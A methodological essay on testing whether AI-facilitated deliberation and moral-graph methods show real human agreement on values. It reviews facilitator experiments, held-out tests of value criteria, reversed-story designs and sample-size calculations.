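No published experiment appears to have varied the storyteller in a moral graph. But researchers have varied the AI in group discussions, and the most detailed results come from Google DeepMind. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide donations among three charities. In each of three rounds, members privately split a budget, discussed it by live text chat for five minutes, and split it again. The researchers scored consensus from 0 to 100, according to how closely the members' splits matched. The donations were real and totalled $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went.

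In the first study, 68 groups each worked with three AI facilitators in turn (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), all with the same short prompt. In the second, 225 groups had one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini. Gemini mainly summarised the discussion in one of its rounds, and in the other it monitored for problems such as premature agreement and asked questions to address them.

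The facilitators did not raise consensus significantly in either study. They had little room to, because the median score after the first discussion was already 91. The payment rule rewarded groups for agreeing, which probably explains some of that high score, so the score is weak evidence of whether three strangers value the same causes.

The facilitators did change where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators shifted the allocations by repeatedly restating the splits that members proposed. If one person suggested giving a charity 10% when the others had 30% in mind, the 10% became a number for everyone to respond to.

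Parisi and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it involves 18 comparisons (nine charities under two strategies). But both shifts had p-values below 0.001, and the chance of getting even one such result by luck in 18 comparisons is about 2%.

Researchers who repeat a values study with a second model should compare not only the level of agreement but also which value wins, which way each arrow in the moral graph points, and how far the winning value moved. Agreement could be 80% both times but on different values.

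Participants also preferred the rounds with an AI facilitator, and many praised it for including everyone, but the gap between the most and least talkative members was much the same without it. In the first study, people liked Gemini and GPT more than Haiku, although those two wrote more than twice as many words and their groups typed slightly fewer messages. People's satisfaction with a facilitator is therefore poor evidence of how it affected their discussion.

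The finding on consensus is a little less firm than one would expect from the sample sizes. By the researchers' formula, the first study needed 86 groups and the second needed 264, but drop-outs left both short. The estimated effects were consistently positive, so a small gain from facilitation remains possible.

Models can also differ in how far their proposals depart from people's initial views. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) compares ChatGPT 4.0, Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba as writers of consensus proposals in discussions of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. ChatGPT's proposals stayed close to what participants had said at the start, and participants agreed quickly. With slower models, participants took four or five rounds to accept the text. Both outcomes count as consensus, but people may accept a proposal that already fits their views without changing those views.

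A procedure's effects are easier to see when the task has a correct answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to find the best of several candidates with no AI, with an AI that worked with members individually, or with one that worked with the whole group. The group-level AI was best at bringing out information. In half of its groups, two or three members ended up knowing all the best candidate's exceptional qualities. But groups with the individual-level AI learned less and used it better, choosing correctly in nearly every case where at least one member had good reason to. So a procedure that spreads reasons more widely doesn't necessarily produce better-founded agreement. This kind of failure is much harder to notice in values studies, because they have no answer key.

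The order in which a model reads people's opinions could affect the group statement it writes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a 2023 British experiment with AI-written consensus statements, in which the researchers shuffled each set of opinions about 20 ways, turning 301 prompts into 6,020. Shuffling reduces any effect of order but doesn't measure it. A researcher could measure it by giving the system the same five opinions on the voting age in 20 different orders and counting how often the winning statement favours 16.

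*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a related check called knockout regeneration. The researcher removes one person's opinion, has the model write the statement again, and looks for clauses that disappear. Models often word things differently each time. To avoid mistaking this variation for that person's influence, the researcher should also regenerate the statement several times with every opinion included.

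### Testing a result on new people

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a held-out test. It uses data from OpenAI's ranking study, whose participants ranked responses to each prompt and also rated criteria for a good response, from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do). They could add their own criteria.

The researchers published two versions of the results. The full version keeps every usable criterion, about 15 per prompt, including ones that conflict. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, others wanted the Islamic context, and the core version includes neither request.

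To test the criteria, the researchers had a model write new responses to 140 of the prompts, then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank them. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of the comparisons among both the original and the new participants.

That accuracy is modest, since guessing would be right 50% of the time, but raters also disagree with one another, so no set of criteria could reach 100%. It is still evidence that one group's criteria can predict another's choices. The full and core versions ordered pairs of responses the same way about 90% of the time. Dropping the conflicts therefore made little difference to prediction, though anyone who saw only the core list would think people had agreed about Senegal.

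Hitzig and colleagues warn that different prompts, populations and ways of combining ratings lead to different criteria and scores. A moral-graph study could copy their design by drawing the arrows from one sample and using them to predict which cards a second sample will choose.

### What result would count

Researchers can use reversed stories to separate readers' preferences from their readiness to say yes. As before, *a* is the share who say yes regardless, but it now also covers readers whom any good story persuades. Of the rest, *q* is the share who think B is wiser than A. If nobody answers "not sure", the yes-saying formula gives a yes rate of a + (1 − a)q for the story from A to B, and a + (1 − a)(1 − q) for its reverse. The two rates add up to 1 + a, so the researcher can work out *a* and then *q*.

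| Yes to "A to B" | Yes to "B to A" | Would say yes to either | Of the rest, prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 71% |
| 70% | 50% | 20% | 63% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

A study that used only the story from A to B would report 80% in three of these rows. In the last row, readers who weren't just going along with the story were evenly split. The calculation assumes the two stories are equally persuasive, which is another reason to use several writers.

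A reasonable standard for convergence on a pair would require that people who saw only the cards were divided, but that most people who read a story chose the same card, whichever direction the story ran and whoever wrote it. The yes rate for the direction toward that card should also be clearly above the rate for the sham pair. New participants should choose the same card too, and after two weeks the original participants should have changed their answers little more often than they did within a single session.

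If 60 out of 100 pairs pass, the researchers should publish a graph with 60 arrows and list the other 40 pairs. If the pairs that pass are all about tone and none are about what to tell the girl considering an abortion, that shows where people converge.

The winning cards also have to stay specific. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that groups with a high proportion of AI agents converged strongly, but on wording that was more abstract and carried less information. Researchers can test a winning card by showing it to outsiders with two replies to the same user and asking which reply fits the card better. If the outsiders can't tell, the card is too vague to show that people agree on much.

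### Ninety votes in each direction

The sample size depends on how big a gap between the two directions the researchers want to detect. For yes rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of votes needed in each direction is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a study would wrongly report a gap one time in 20 if there were none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so a study would detect a real gap of this size four times in five. If 70% say yes one way and 50% the other, n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04, or about 90.

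A graph with 100 edges would then need 100 × 2 × 90 = 18,000 votes, or 6,000 participants casting three votes each, compared with 500 participants in the original study. With about 15 votes on an edge, seven or eight in each direction, the original study had roughly a one-in-eight chance of detecting a gap this size. Parisi and colleagues could use far fewer people because every group went through every condition and served as its own comparison. That doesn't work here, because someone who has just read why curiosity is wiser than discipline can't judge the opposite story without being influenced by the first.

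Testing 100 edges also raises the risk of false alarms. If direction made no difference to any of them, about five would still appear to show a gap. A cut-off strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would require about 215 votes in each direction on each edge, and so more than 14,000 participants.

There are cheaper designs, depending on the question:

| Question | Votes | Participants |
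|---|---|---|
| Does direction matter on average, across all the edges? | 1,500 | 500 |
| Do most edges have a very large gap, such as 75% against 25%? | About 3,000 | About 1,000 |
| Do 20 edges, drawn at random, have a gap of 70% against 50%? | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Does each of 100 edges have that gap? | 18,000 | 6,000 |

The top row shows that 500 people would have been enough to test whether reversing the stories mattered. With 750 votes in each direction, the researchers could have detected an average gap of about seven points, or slightly more because each person's three votes tend to be similar. An average can hide edges that go the wrong way, but a gap near zero would have been a serious problem for the whole graph.

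In the design with 20 edges, researchers should expect only about 16 to reach significance even if all 20 have the full gap, because each test has 80% power. They should state this in the registration so that readers don't mistake the four or so expected misses for failures of convergence.

Language models could also play the participants to save money, but the results would be hard to trust. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses simulated groups as evidence about people should test them on held-out discussions with a preregistered analysis, score the simulated and human groups on the same baseline, and disclose the model, version and prompt. Simulated readers could help find confusing stories before a study begins, but using them for the votes would add agreement from the source the study is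 trying to rule out.

### Which tests the researchers have run

The table covers the original study in each family. "Not run" means that the published accounts describe no such test.

| Test | Moral graph | Habermas Machine | Public constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly reversed stories or wording | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Different writers | Not run | Partly run: human mediators in one experiment | Not run |
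| Sham version | Not run | Partly run: some revised statements ignored members' critiques | Not run |
| Forced choice | Not run | Partly run: members ranked statements but rated their own positions on a scale | Not run |
| All items reported | Partly run: data released, contested pairs left out of the graph | Run: results for all nine assembly questions, data released | Partly run: votes released, but moderators had removed most submissions |
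| Held-out groups | Not run | Partly run: several separate sets of groups, all in the UK | Partly run: a second sample voted on some of the same statements |
| Delayed retest | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Registered hypotheses | Not run | Not run for the assembly-wide shifts, which the researchers call exploratory | Not run |

The Habermas Machine has the best record on these tests, largely because its researchers built comparison groups into the experiments. They also released their questions and data, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes, so other teams can reanalyse the results without recruiting new participants.

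The second sample for the public constitution comes from Klingefjord and colleagues' own Polis vote on rules for a chatbot, which began with 25 of the original statements. They did not report whether the same statements ranked highest. Both sets of votes are public, so anyone could check whether the shared statements with broad support in one sample also had it in the other.

The moral graph makes the boldest claim of the three methods but is missing the most tests. Before a very capable AI adds its own arrows to the graph, the Meaning Alignment Institute wants the reasoning to be hard to fake and possible for people to check, and it wants a series of sound steps not to lead somewhere "biased or bizarre". Sham pairs and reversed stories would test whether people can tell good reasoning from bad. To test the series of steps, researchers could show a new group only the first and last cards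 in a chain of arrows and ask which is wiser. If people approve each step from Obedience to Routine to Finding Out Why, but the new group prefers Obedience to Finding Out Why, then support for each step does not amount to support for the whole chain, and the PageRank winner has less support than its score implies.
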